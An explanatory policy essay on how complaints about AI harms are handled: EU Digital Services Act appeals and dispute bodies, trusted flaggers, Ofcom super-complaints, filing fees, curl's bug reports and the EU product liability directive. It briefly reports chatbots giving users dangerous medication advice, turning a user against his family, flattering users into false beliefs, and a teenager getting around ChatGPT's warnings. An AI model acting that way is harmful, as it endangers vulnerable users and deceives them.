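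But a correction would have had to come quickly, because the mother needed help while her son was off his medication. Even a fast statistical test can't detect a problem until other families report the same thing, and NHTSA's investigations generally take up to a year once they begin. A correction also does nothing about harm that has already happened. A man who lost his job because a chatbot invented a criminal conviction needs his employer to know the truth. Some serious harms never form a pattern, because they happen to one person in unusual circumstances.

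An agency can do more for people who report harm, even if it doesn't decide every case. Anyone may formally petition NHTSA to open an investigation, and if the agency refuses, it must publish its reasons. The CPSC passes reports to the manufacturer, which at least gives the company a chance to help. Dai and colleagues suggest contacting people whose reports helped reveal a problem and telling them what changed. These steps cost far less than investigating every report, though none guarantees redress.

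An agency that wants only good data still has a practical reason to answer the people who report. Bommasani and colleagues note that reporting is often poor even when the law requires it, as with vaccine reactions. If people learn that nothing happens after they report, fewer will bother, and those who stop may not be typical. People who are ill or confused might stop first, which would make a chatbot look safer for the users it harms most.

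The EU has already largely adopted the second view for complaints under Article 85 of the AI Act. Authorities must take these complaints into account but need not rule on them. This is defensible if harmed people can seek redress elsewhere and learn this from the complaint form before they start filling it in. A parent who believes an official is looking into her son's case may wait for a reply instead of calling his doctor or the company.

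## Third view: let companies and certified outside bodies decide first

On the third view, calling the company is the right first step. OpenAI could have looked into what ChatGPT was telling the Utah mother's son and changed it, while a regulator would have had to ask OpenAI to do so. If the company's answer is bad, an independent body should review it. The regulator can then leave individual cases alone and focus on whether the company handles complaints properly.

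Large online platforms already work this way when they decide which posts to remove, and they handle more cases than any public body could. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users in the EU contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeals, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. The ICO, by comparison, fell badly behind with 76,743 complaints in a year. The many reversals suggest that the platforms' first decisions are often poor, but the platforms did correct nearly 50 million of them.

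Regulators have begun to watch the system as the view recommends. Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible breaches of the EU rules in 2025, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. The regulator opened 26 proceedings, focusing on whether companies let people report illegal content properly and explain their decisions. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), announced in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on what it does when users report suspected hate and terror content.

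### One complaint under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Suppose a woman in Belgium finds an AI-generated fake nude picture of herself on Instagram. The DSA gives her several ways to get it removed.

She starts by sending Instagram a notice under Article 16. In it, she should explain why the picture is illegal and give its exact web address, her name and email address, and a statement that she believes the notice is accurate. Instagram must confirm receipt, make a timely decision and tell her how to challenge it. If the notice is precise enough for a careful company to see that the picture is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the law treats Instagram as knowing about the picture. Instagram may then lose its protection from liability for what users post.

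If Instagram refuses to remove the picture, Article 20 gives her at least six months to appeal to the company for free. Qualified staff have to supervise the appeal, so software alone can't decide it. If Instagram does remove the picture, the person who posted it has the same right of appeal.

Article 21 also lets her take the refusal to any certified out-of-court dispute body, and its wording doesn't require her to appeal to Instagram first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Nine such bodies exist, and they differ in what they review. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, checks whether a platform followed its own rules, not whether content is illegal, so she would have to argue there that the picture breaks Instagram's rules on nudity. User Rights, based in Berlin, also reviews some cases against the law.

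Finally, she could ask for help from a trusted flagger, an organisation that a national regulator has recognised as expert, accurate and independent of the platforms. Article 22 requires platforms to deal with its notices first. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) counts more than 70 trusted flaggers, including Someturva, which works on online harassment and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Instagram would still have to check for itself whether the picture was illegal. A regulator can suspend or remove the status of a flagger that sends many poor notices.

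### What the dispute bodies have decided

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures. They cover the year from April 2025 to March 2026.

| Stage | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Received | More than 24,000 |
| In scope, with enough information | 12,400 |
| Decided by the end of March 2026 | 10,285 |
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 |
| Platform's decision upheld after review | 1,193 |
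| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 |

If a platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre rules for the user without seeing it. These default decisions made up 72% of all decisions. Most concerned suspended accounts, where the centre needs to see the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

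Users therefore "won" about 88% of decisions, but this is very weak evidence of who was right. The centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Even this isn't the platforms' general error rate, because people choose which decisions to dispute. Nearly half of the reviewed cases, many of them sent in by campaign groups, were about posts that the platform had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. The centre overturned 70% of these decisions and 48% of the rest.

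User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of them because they fell outside Article 21. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded. This figure includes many cases without evidence. In disputes about restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% of the cases on the basis of missing information.

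Its results varied widely by platform. TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's view in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and less than 7% against Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more, but Appeals Centre Europe has had similar trouble getting evidence from Meta.

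TikTok doesn't always comply either. In March 2026 a media charity complained to Appeals Centre Europe about a video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say things about the war in Ukraine. The centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April.

### Who pays, and why the rulings do not bind

Platforms pay for the dispute bodies, and users pay nothing or a nominal fee. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. If the user wins, the platform pays all the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The body may not charge platforms more than its own costs.

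A dispute body can charge for the extra work when it gets more cases, unlike the ICO, whose staff barely grew as complaints surged. A platform can reduce its bill by making better initial decisions.

A dispute body might be too kind to the companies it judges because they pay it. Appeals Centre Europe also began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn*. But complainants choose the body, so one that wants more cases has a reason to favour them. The Act tries to limit both biases by requiring financial independence and forbidding pay that depends on the outcome. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35% of the account suspensions it could review, which doesn't suggest a strong lean either way.

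The complainant's free choice is also part of why a binding ruling would be hard to defend: the platform would have to obey a body, often a private organisation, that the complainant had picked. Under Article 21, the platform must engage in good faith but can reject the result. The user can go to court at any stage, though few people will sue over one picture.

### Can a company judge itself?

Critics object that a company has little reason to find itself at fault, and that an outside body can't correct this if the company may ignore its decisions. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, tested the whole procedure by reporting content it considered illegal. Its report *Rights Without Reach* (2025) concludes that platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are all failing to meet their obligations. Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, cites HateAid's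 results in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Platforms removed 57% of the reported content after HateAid had used every available remedy. HateAid's internal appeals succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025.

HateAid itself judged what was illegal, and some of the platforms' refusals may have been right. But 7.2% is far below the 30% success rate for appeals in general. One likely reason is that many ordinary appeals come from people whose posts or accounts a platform restricted by mistake. A company can easily restore a harmless photo, but removing a post it had earlier refused to remove means admitting that it left something harmful online. Most complaints about AI harm would be more like HateAid's.

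The best answer to the critics is that outside review can work before anyone issues a ruling. User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform and asks it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, although the rate was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Platforms must also publish how often they carry out dispute bodies' decisions, and the Act lists carrying them out among the ways a very large platform can reduce risks to the public. A regulator could therefore use a figure like Meta's 13% as evidence against a platform's whole system, even though it can't enforce any single ruling.

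That depends on regulators acting on what they see. At a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing in November 2026, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after Britain's child safety duties took effect. Nine months is a short time to judge a law, but harmed people have to wait while the regulator finds out whether its approach works.

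### Super-complaints

Ofcom can't investigate an individual's complaint about an online service or order the service to remove a post. It tells people to complain to the company first, and uses the complaints it receives to spot trends. Since 1 January 2026, organisations have been able to bring it a "super-complaint", which describes a pattern of harm and supplies the evidence. Bristows, a law firm, notes that similar procedures exist for other British regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority.

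Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) sets out who may use the procedure. Ofcom has no fixed list of eligible organisations, so each must show that it represents users or the public, is independent of the services and regularly contributes expertise to public debate about online safety. Its complaint must identify the services and the features or conduct that create a risk of significant harm. The evidence must be current and objective, and Ofcom must be able to verify it. Ofcom decides within 30 days whether the organisation is eligible and usually responds to the complaint within 90 days.

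This is much easier for the regulator than reading thousands of separate letters. A charity first sorts the complaints, removes duplicates and looks for the pattern, and Ofcom has to answer by a deadline. As with a recall, the people in the charity's file may benefit if the service changes, but they get no decision about their own cases.

Ofcom said in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026), dated 16 July, that it had not yet received any super-complaints. The procedure was only six months old, but the standard of evidence may also be deterring organisations. A charity with 185 unverified stories about chatbot delusions, like those that Morrin and colleagues analysed, would have trouble meeting that standard. A complaint about a single company must also explain why the issue is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people.

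### Which AI harms these rules cover

The fake picture on Instagram is a public post, so the DSA covers it as it would a real photograph. The woman can give its web address, and anyone reviewing the case can look at it. But her notice covers only that post, so she has to report any copies other people make, and the company whose software made the picture is not involved in the case. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop such images spreading. Such measures could spare victims from having to report every copy.

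The European Commission has said that the DSA could also cover large AI models built into services it has already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. If Grok, the chatbot built into X, publishes an illegal image in a public reply, people can report it much like any other post.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. None of these duties lets a user appeal against a harmful answer in a private conversation. Article 16 applies to hosting services, which store content for users, and Articles 20 to 22 apply to online platforms. Being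 a search engine doesn't by itself make ChatGPT either of these. The designation also doesn't appear to deal separately with the chat function, which many people use without searching the web.

Even if Article 16 did apply, it would fit the Utah case poorly. A notice has to identify illegal content, and advice to stop taking medication isn't necessarily illegal. Deleting the advice would also do little good once the man had read it. His mother needed OpenAI to change how ChatGPT would answer him next time.

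If the family had lived in Dublin, a more modest duty in Article 12 could have helped. It requires search engines and other online intermediaries to give users an easily found electronic contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. But the mother was not a user, and the article sets no deadline for a reply.

For private chats, the EU has therefore adopted the part of the third view that concerns regulators but not the parts that help individuals. The risk assessments may still be useful. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect them to cover mental well-being, so OpenAI may have to examine whether ChatGPT worsens delusions in general. An outside body would need the conversation to settle one family's complaint, but platforms often fail to send such bodies even a single post. These bodies would need a firmer right to the records, which is central to the fifth view.

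### Flagging harms that leave no public post

A trusted flagger can search a platform for illegal posts but not for private conversations, so the user or a relative would have to bring the conversation to it. The obvious candidates for this role are organisations that harmed people already contact. A suicide prevention charity or a support group such as the Human Line Project could flag dangerous conversations, and a trade union could collect cases of unfair hiring software. With the user's permission, a trained person could read the conversation, remove what the company doesn't need and send the company an urgent notice.

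The DSA doesn't give such organisations priority with a chatbot company, but a company could offer it voluntarily. Platforms did this before the law required it. A study for the European Commission found 47 voluntary flagging schemes, 31 run by platforms, according to *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). The schemes often chose their members by reputation. An AI company that picked its own flaggers might prefer uncritical ones, so it would be better for a regulator to choose them.

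It would also be harder to know which flaggers to trust. A regulator can check a flagger's accuracy on a sample of public posts. Accounts of delusions are harder to judge, and even the clinicians in Morrin and colleagues' study often disagreed about them. A flagger for chatbot harm should therefore vouch for a narrower claim, such as a chatbot having told a user to stop taking prescribed medication. Someone could check that against the conversation without deciding what caused the user's illness.

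A deeper problem is that recognised organisations favour the causes they know. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers for *There is literally zero funding*. The flaggers can use their status only for the kinds of illegal content they registered for, and several had no extra money or staff for the work. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Another complained that Meta accepts only 20 links at a time. The researchers warn that some causes will gain a flagger and others won't. These seven organisations may not be typical, but the burdens they describe would be hardest on a small group concerned with a new kind of harm.

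Harms from chatbots are often new in this way. A child protection charity has staff who recognise an illegal image, but in early 2025 few organisations would have known how to assess the case of a man whose chatbot was turning him against his parents. Giving priority to known harms could push his mother's complaint further down the queue.

Recognised groups do have an advantage that is hard to give up, because they can use local expertise to find harms that large companies miss. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform's decision in 68% of the more than 1,000 disputes it reviewed from three groups that work on hate speech. Many of the posts reported by one of these groups, digiQ in Slovakia, were in Slovak and had escaped the platforms' automated filters. A regulator could keep this benefit and reduce the bias by paying for flaggers in neglected fields and requiring companies to reserve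 some staff time for complaints from everyone else. That reserved time matters most for harms that nobody has yet learned to recognise.

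## Fourth view: make complaints harder or costlier to file

If a company reserves staff time for complaints from the public, people with chatbots can use it up with very little effort. In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, Buck (2026), who runs the financial firm GSI Group, describes a complaint that covered investment performance, data protection, vulnerability, compensation and several other matters. He found that some points needed a proper investigation and that staff could check others fairly quickly. He could not tell whether AI had written the complaint.

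The fourth view is that senders should bear more of the burden, through friction such as a fee, an identity check or a required earlier step. Someone who has lost £5,000 will put up with a little friction, but someone who is trying their luck may not bother. Staff then receive fewer complaints and can give each one more time. They also have to guess less about who is telling the truth, because senders, who know most about their own cases, decide which are worth pursuing.

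### How a small cost can sort complaints

The economic argument comes from work on welfare benefits. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) asked how a government could direct help to people in need when it can't observe need directly. One of their answers was an "ordeal", a burden that applicants must accept but that helps nobody in itself. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain only 10. If a tedious application procedure would lower each applicant's wellbeing by 11 units, only the first will apply.

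A complainant faces a similar choice. Filing is worthwhile if

$$q \times B > c$$

where *q* is the complainant's own estimate of the chance of success, *B* is what success would bring and *c* is the cost of filing. A higher *c* removes complaints with little chance or little at stake. It improves the mix only if the cost weighs less on people with valid complaints, compared with what they expect to gain, than on everyone else. Nichols and Zeckhauser state the condition strongly: a restriction must cost impostors substantially more than the people it is meant to help.

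Asking for a conversation log comes close to meeting this condition. A user who still has the conversation can copy it in a few minutes, while someone who made it up would have to forge a log. But this request might have stopped the Utah mother from filing, because the conversations were her son's.

The invented agency in the earlier example received 50,000 reports after its flood, of which 200 were true. Suppose it introduces a fee that deters 90% of the people with false reports and 20% of those with true ones. It then receives 5,140 reports, of which 160 are true. The fee sorts exactly as well as the agency's first check did, and nobody has to read the other 44,860 reports. If the fee deters 90% of both groups, the workload is about the same, but only 20 of the 200 harmed people file reports. The agency might never notice this loss, because it can audit the reports it dismissed but not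 the ones that nobody filed.

Making complaints harder to file does not necessarily sort them better. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* reports a field experiment with a cash-transfer programme in Indonesia. The burden of applying could usefully influence who applied, but moving the application site further away deterred rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. The paper estimates that waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, to detectably improve the selection.

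Another problem with making AI complaints harder or costlier to file is that people consider mainly what they themselves stand to gain. A subscriber might not pay $50 to dispute a $200 charge, even if the same billing fault affected 10,000 other people. An agency looking for dangerous products needs reports from people who expect nothing in return, and a fee would deter them first. Fees and other barriers are therefore better suited to disputes about one person's money than to safety warnings.

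### Writing no longer shows effort

Complaint bodies used to have some filter without designing one, because writing a letter took effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured what happened to a similar filter in hiring. They studied Freelancer.com, where people apply for small coding jobs with a short proposal and a price, and used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the advertised job.

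Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised the applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, a large advantage when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it took time, and people who spent more time on a proposal were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired.

For jobs posted after March 2024, the advantage was worth only about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. This simulated market is more extreme than the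 real one has been so far, because real employers still paid something for a well-tailored proposal.

Complaint staff have probably lost a similar clue, but it was less useful to them than to employers. Able workers found it easier to write a good proposal, so the effort required helped employers identify them. People with valid complaints don't necessarily find writing easier than others do, and someone in the middle of a delusional breakdown may find it almost impossible. AI removes a partly unfair filter but leaves staff with little to replace it.

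The barriers that AI doesn't remove are fees, proof of identity, time spent in person and the legal risk of lying. Even these may deter people less than before, because people decide whether to file based on their own estimate of success, and an overly agreeable chatbot may convince them that a hopeless case is strong. For example, a fee might not have deterred the user who submitted "confirmation" from three versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI had stolen their ideas.

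### What happened when an ombudsman charged

The clearest example of this approach is the fee that the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has charged since 1 April 2025 to claims companies and law firms that bring cases for consumers. Complaints are still free for people who file their own, and for charities, unpaid representatives, and friends and relatives who help. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2025) announced that each representative could bring ten free cases a year and would then pay £250 per case, with £175 back if the complaint succeeded.

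The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging claims management companies and other professional representatives* explains the amount. Taking in a case cost about £75, and adjusting staff numbers to volatile demand added about £175. The financial firm normally pays £650 per case, but only £475 if a charged representative loses or withdraws the complaint. The ombudsman therefore collects £725 whoever wins, and has no financial reason to favour either side.

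The refund means that weak cases cost more to bring than strong ones. Suppose a representative keeps 25% of whatever the client wins. Ignoring its other costs, it will bring a case only if

$$q \times 25\%\ \text{of the award} > £250 - q \times £175$$

To break even, a representative needs a chance of success of about 18% on a £5,000 claim and 59% on a £1,000 claim. A £300 claim would break even only if it were certain to succeed, since the representative would earn £75 and pay £75. The charge therefore screens out small claims as well as weak ones. Representatives told the ombudsman that they often dropped lower-value cases and concentrated on those more likely to win.

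The Financial Ombudsman Service reviewed the results after a year. Its figures leave out complaints about motor finance commission, and the upheld rates for 2025/26 cover only the first three quarters.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| Upheld rate for those cases | 25% | 37% |
| Share of closed represented cases that the client or representative abandoned | 19% | 1% |
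| Cases directly from consumers | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Upheld rate for direct cases | 35% | 30% |

The ombudsman concludes that the charge is working as intended. It did save work, with almost 27,000 fewer abandoned and withdrawn cases from representatives. But the number of represented cases fell by 92%, so the higher upheld rate applies to far fewer people. By a rough estimate, the charge reduced strong cases almost as much as weak ones. If the upheld rates held for all the cases referred, successful represented complaints fell by 88%, from about 21,300 to 2,600, and unsuccessful ones fell by 93%, from about 63,900 to 4,500.

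Some of those consumers could have complained directly and kept the whole award. The ombudsman cites the 14% rise in direct cases as evidence that people still have access. But it upheld a smaller share of those cases, so the number of successful ones probably stayed about the same. Direct cases therefore seem unlikely to account for the 18,700 missing successes.

That doesn't prove that 18,700 people lost money they were owed. Many 2025/26 cases were still open, and representatives may have been running fewer mass campaigns for other reasons. They may also have hurried to file before the charge began, which would exaggerate the fall. Early filing can't explain the whole fall, because the number of cases was already high months before the ombudsman made the final rules. Legal Futures' *Case fees causes collapse in number of law firm complaints to FOS* reports that representatives brought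 37,100 cases in July to September 2024 and 4,300 in the same period of 2025.

Financial firms didn't report a similar fall in the complaints they received, so the charge seems to have kept cases from reaching the ombudsman without stopping people from complaining. Representatives gave mixed accounts of whether firms were settling more of these complaints, so it is unclear how many clients got a fair offer and how many gave up.

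The charge is also a poor test of how to handle a flood of AI-written letters from individuals, because individuals don't pay it. Only 43 firms had to pay in the first year. A claims company can calculate its chances across thousands of cases and adjust, whereas an individual complains perhaps once in several years and may not know whether the case is good. The ombudsman's success in changing how businesses behave is therefore weak evidence of which injured chatbot users a fee would deter.

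### What happened when curl stopped paying

The volunteers behind curl reduced the expected benefit of sending a report instead of making reports harder or more expensive to send. In the inequality above, a lower *B* has much the same effect as a higher *c*. Until February 2026, the project rewarded people who found security flaws, and this attracted reports that chatbots had made up. According to the technology news site LWN, when the volunteers questioned a sender, they often got only a chatbot's apology, passed along by the sender.

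Ending the reward didn't reduce the number of reports for long, and by April they were more frequent and more often real. In late May, curl's founder wrote in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) that more than one report was arriving a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were detailed and usually good, and he was spending almost all his time on them.

The better quality is more likely due to AI tools having become much better at finding flaws than to the end of the reward. According to *High-Quality Chaos*, when Stenberg asked other open-source projects whether they had seen the same change, more than 20 said yes, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. They can't all have improved because curl stopped paying. Curl also changed where people sent reports twice in early 2026, which makes the effect of the reward even harder to isolate.

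In July curl took friction to its extreme and accepted no vulnerability reports. One person emailed Stenberg anyway, and he ignored the email. The volunteers rested and caught up on other work, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls the closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He expected a surge when curl reopened in August, but only seven reports came in the first week, one of them describing a real flaw, according to his weekly update of 8 August 2026. At the earlier rate, about 30 reports would have arrived during the closure, and most of those do not seem to have been held back until curl reopened.

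This would be riskier for a complaint body. If a researcher gives up on reporting a flaw, another may well find it later, but nobody else can report what a chatbot did to a particular person. Curl also didn't owe its researchers a reward, whereas cutting compensation to discourage weak complaints would take money from people with valid ones.

The relief didn't last either. Since 26 October, people have had to report minor flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg describes the change as part of a survival strategy in the post announcing it, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, even though invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. He notes in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. One of the worst in years came from an Anthropic service that scans open-source software, and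 the volunteers would have turned that report away if they had refused every report that involved AI.

### Choosing a form of friction

Complaint bodies can choose from several measures. Most of them reduce how many complaints arrive but do nothing about how long each one is.

| Measure | Reduces the number? | Reduces length and complexity? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Yes | No | Excludes people with little money |
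| Deposit, refunded on success | Yes, especially weak cases | No | Penalises true complaints that the sender can't prove |
| Identity check | Yes, if one sender uses many names | No | Deters people who are afraid or ashamed |
| Cap on complaints per person | Yes, from frequent senders | No | Blocks someone wronged many times |
| Cap on pages | Hardly | Yes | May cut out evidence in complicated cases |
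| Complaining to the company first | Yes, for the outside body | Sometimes, by narrowing the dispute | Delays urgent cases |
| Signed statement of truth | Yes, for deliberate lies | No | Doesn't stop sincere mistakes |

A refundable deposit seems the fairest option in principle because people with stronger cases expect to lose less, but the strength of a case depends on what the person can prove. With a £100 deposit, someone with a 90% chance of success expects to lose £10, and someone with a 10% chance expects to lose £90. Someone whose chatbot conversation has disappeared may lose the deposit because they can't prove a true complaint. The body handling complaints could reduce this unfairness by refunding everyone who complained in good faith, but it would then have to judge good faith as well.

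Identity checks matter partly because other measures depend on them. A cap on complaints per person is useless if one person can file under 50 names, and signing a false statement carries little legal risk if nobody knows who signed it. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems for the most exposed services. These systems can enforce limits automatically, and they can make filing easier for honest users by filling in details the government already holds. But they take years to build, and many people would rather not attach their official identity to a complaint about a private breakdown.

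For long AI-written complaints, limits on length or staff time are more promising than fees. UK law already limits the staff time spent on freedom of information requests by letting public bodies rely on a cost limit. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* lists this rule among several, and notes that lawmakers designed none of them for machine-generated requests. A complaint body could ask for a two-page summary with the conversation attached, and read the conversation only if the summary raised a serious issue.

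Requiring people to complain to the company first works only if the company has a functioning complaint channel. Under a strict rule, the regulator would have sent the Utah mother back to look for OpenAI's phone number. The requirement should lapse if the company doesn't answer within a short time, and it shouldn't apply when someone is in immediate danger.

Governments will probably turn to friction whether or not it is the best answer. Schmitz and colleagues found that it is the fastest response to deploy, because it needs little new infrastructure, and that public bodies had already used it in 14 of the 84 cases they studied. Japanese authorities, for instance, blocked some IP addresses from submitting to a public consultation. Hiring staff or redesigning a service takes much longer, so an unprepared office may have no other option once complaints surge.

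The same researchers warn that friction most burdens people who are poor, vulnerable or less comfortable with computers. It may also fail to deter determined adversaries, and AI tools may learn to overcome some of it, as they already have with the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The strongest case is for charging businesses that file in bulk, refunding them when they win, and keeping filing free for everyone else. Even then, the ombudsman's figures suggest that a body should start with a lower fee for small claims and check how far the number of successful complaints falls.

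## Fifth view: make whoever holds the records prove what happened

A fee or a deposit is hardest on people who have a true complaint but can't prove it. In many AI cases the proof exists, but the company has it. OpenAI, unlike the Utah mother, could look up what ChatGPT told her son, which version of the model he was using and whether its safety software had flagged the conversation.

On the fifth view, the company should have to produce the evidence, and should lose if it doesn't. A company can often disprove a false complaint by searching its own records, while someone with a true complaint may be unable to prove it however much they spend, so the view does not assume that most complainants are truthful. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people they injure, so disclosure gives some of the investigating to whoever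 can do it most easily.

### The EU's new product liability law

The law closest to this view is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products that enter the EU market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Its preamble (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) confirms that this includes AI systems that people use over the internet.

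The directive is milder than the fifth view, because the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the person has sued and shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also make the company compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form. The company can ask for the claimant's evidence too.

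The court must also presume a defect or causation in some situations, unless the company proves otherwise:

| Situation | What the court presumes | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It won't hand over the conversation |
| The product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | A high-risk system doesn't keep the logs that the law requires |
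| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | A medical app multiplies a dose by 100 |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | A chatbot wrongly tells users to stop taking a medicine, and one relapses after stopping |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causation is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain why the model gave the advice |

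The last rule could matter most for AI. According to the preamble, claimants can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how an AI system works. They must still show that their account is likely, which would be hard for a family who can't tell whether a chatbot or an existing illness caused a breakdown.

Chatbot companies may be able to avoid liability under the directive, because the preamble also says that information is not a product. The directive doesn't cover the content of an e-book, and OpenAI could argue that bad medical advice from ChatGPT is no different. A claimant could reply that ChatGPT composes its advice for each user, and that the preamble says manufacturers are responsible if they design a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but nobody can rely on it until a court decides.

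The directive also covers only some kinds of damage: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't count on their own, so a loan applicant rejected by biased software would have to use another law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to get evidence and prove causation in claims that someone was at fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

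The new rules will not help everyone right away, even in the EU. The old law still applies to products already on the market. If an update substantially modifies one of these, the modified version counts as a new product, so a claimant may need the company's records just to find out which law applies. Countries also have to write the directive into national law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

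### Checking the Utah complaint against the logs

A lawsuit would have been too slow for the Utah mother, but a complaint body with the power to demand records could have checked her account.

The body would first need her adult son's permission to read his conversations, and he might refuse if he believed what ChatGPT was telling him about his parents. The body could still ask OpenAI to preserve the records and check them for dangerous advice. That could stop the advice without showing his mother the conversations.

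OpenAI would then need enough information to find the account, such as the son's email address and rough dates. It would have to act quickly because some records are kept only briefly. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI's policy was to keep temporary chats for only 30 days.

The mother's complaint described the advice but did not quote it, so a search for her exact words might find nothing. An investigator would do better to search for the name of the medicine and words such as "dose" and "parents". They would then need to read the messages around each match to tell whether ChatGPT told the son to stop taking his medication or he asked it for a story in which a character stops. If a complainant does quote a passage, the investigator can search for it directly but still has to read the messages around it.

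The investigator would also need to know which model wrote each answer, and what instructions and memories from earlier chats it had at the time. If OpenAI had kept that model, the investigator could rerun the conversation many times from just before the advice. This is a much better test than asking about medication in a new chat, because it includes the months of conversation before the answer. If the model gave dangerous advice in 30 of 100 runs, other users would probably be at risk too. The safety flags would help show whether OpenAI had noticed the problem and what it had done about it.

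Even if these records confirmed that ChatGPT gave the advice, they could not show whether the son followed it, what his doctor had told him, or whether he also used another account or chatbot. They might not prove who was typing. If he described delusions in his first messages, ChatGPT didn't start them, but it may have made them worse. The check could justify changing how ChatGPT answered him, but not necessarily paying compensation.

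Without the company's records, a complaint body often has to rely on screenshots. These are easy to fake, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their browser before taking the picture. A genuine screenshot can also leave out the request that produced the answer. A link to the conversation on the company's website is better evidence. Companies could also digitally sign the conversations that users download, which means adding a code that no longer matches if someone changes a single word. Users could then prove that the text was genuine without the company's help, although they could still leave out other conversations.

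### How both sides have used logs in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found more than 3,000 pages of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone (Business Today, 2025). They sued OpenAI, citing several of these conversations to argue that ChatGPT had separated their son from people who could have supported him (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also said in the complaint that by March 2025 he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day (PPC Land).

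OpenAI used the same conversations to defend itself. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objected that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the full transcripts under seal. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers argued that ChatGPT had told the teenager more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having had suicidal thoughts years before he used it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they also accused him of disguising his intentions to get around the warnings.

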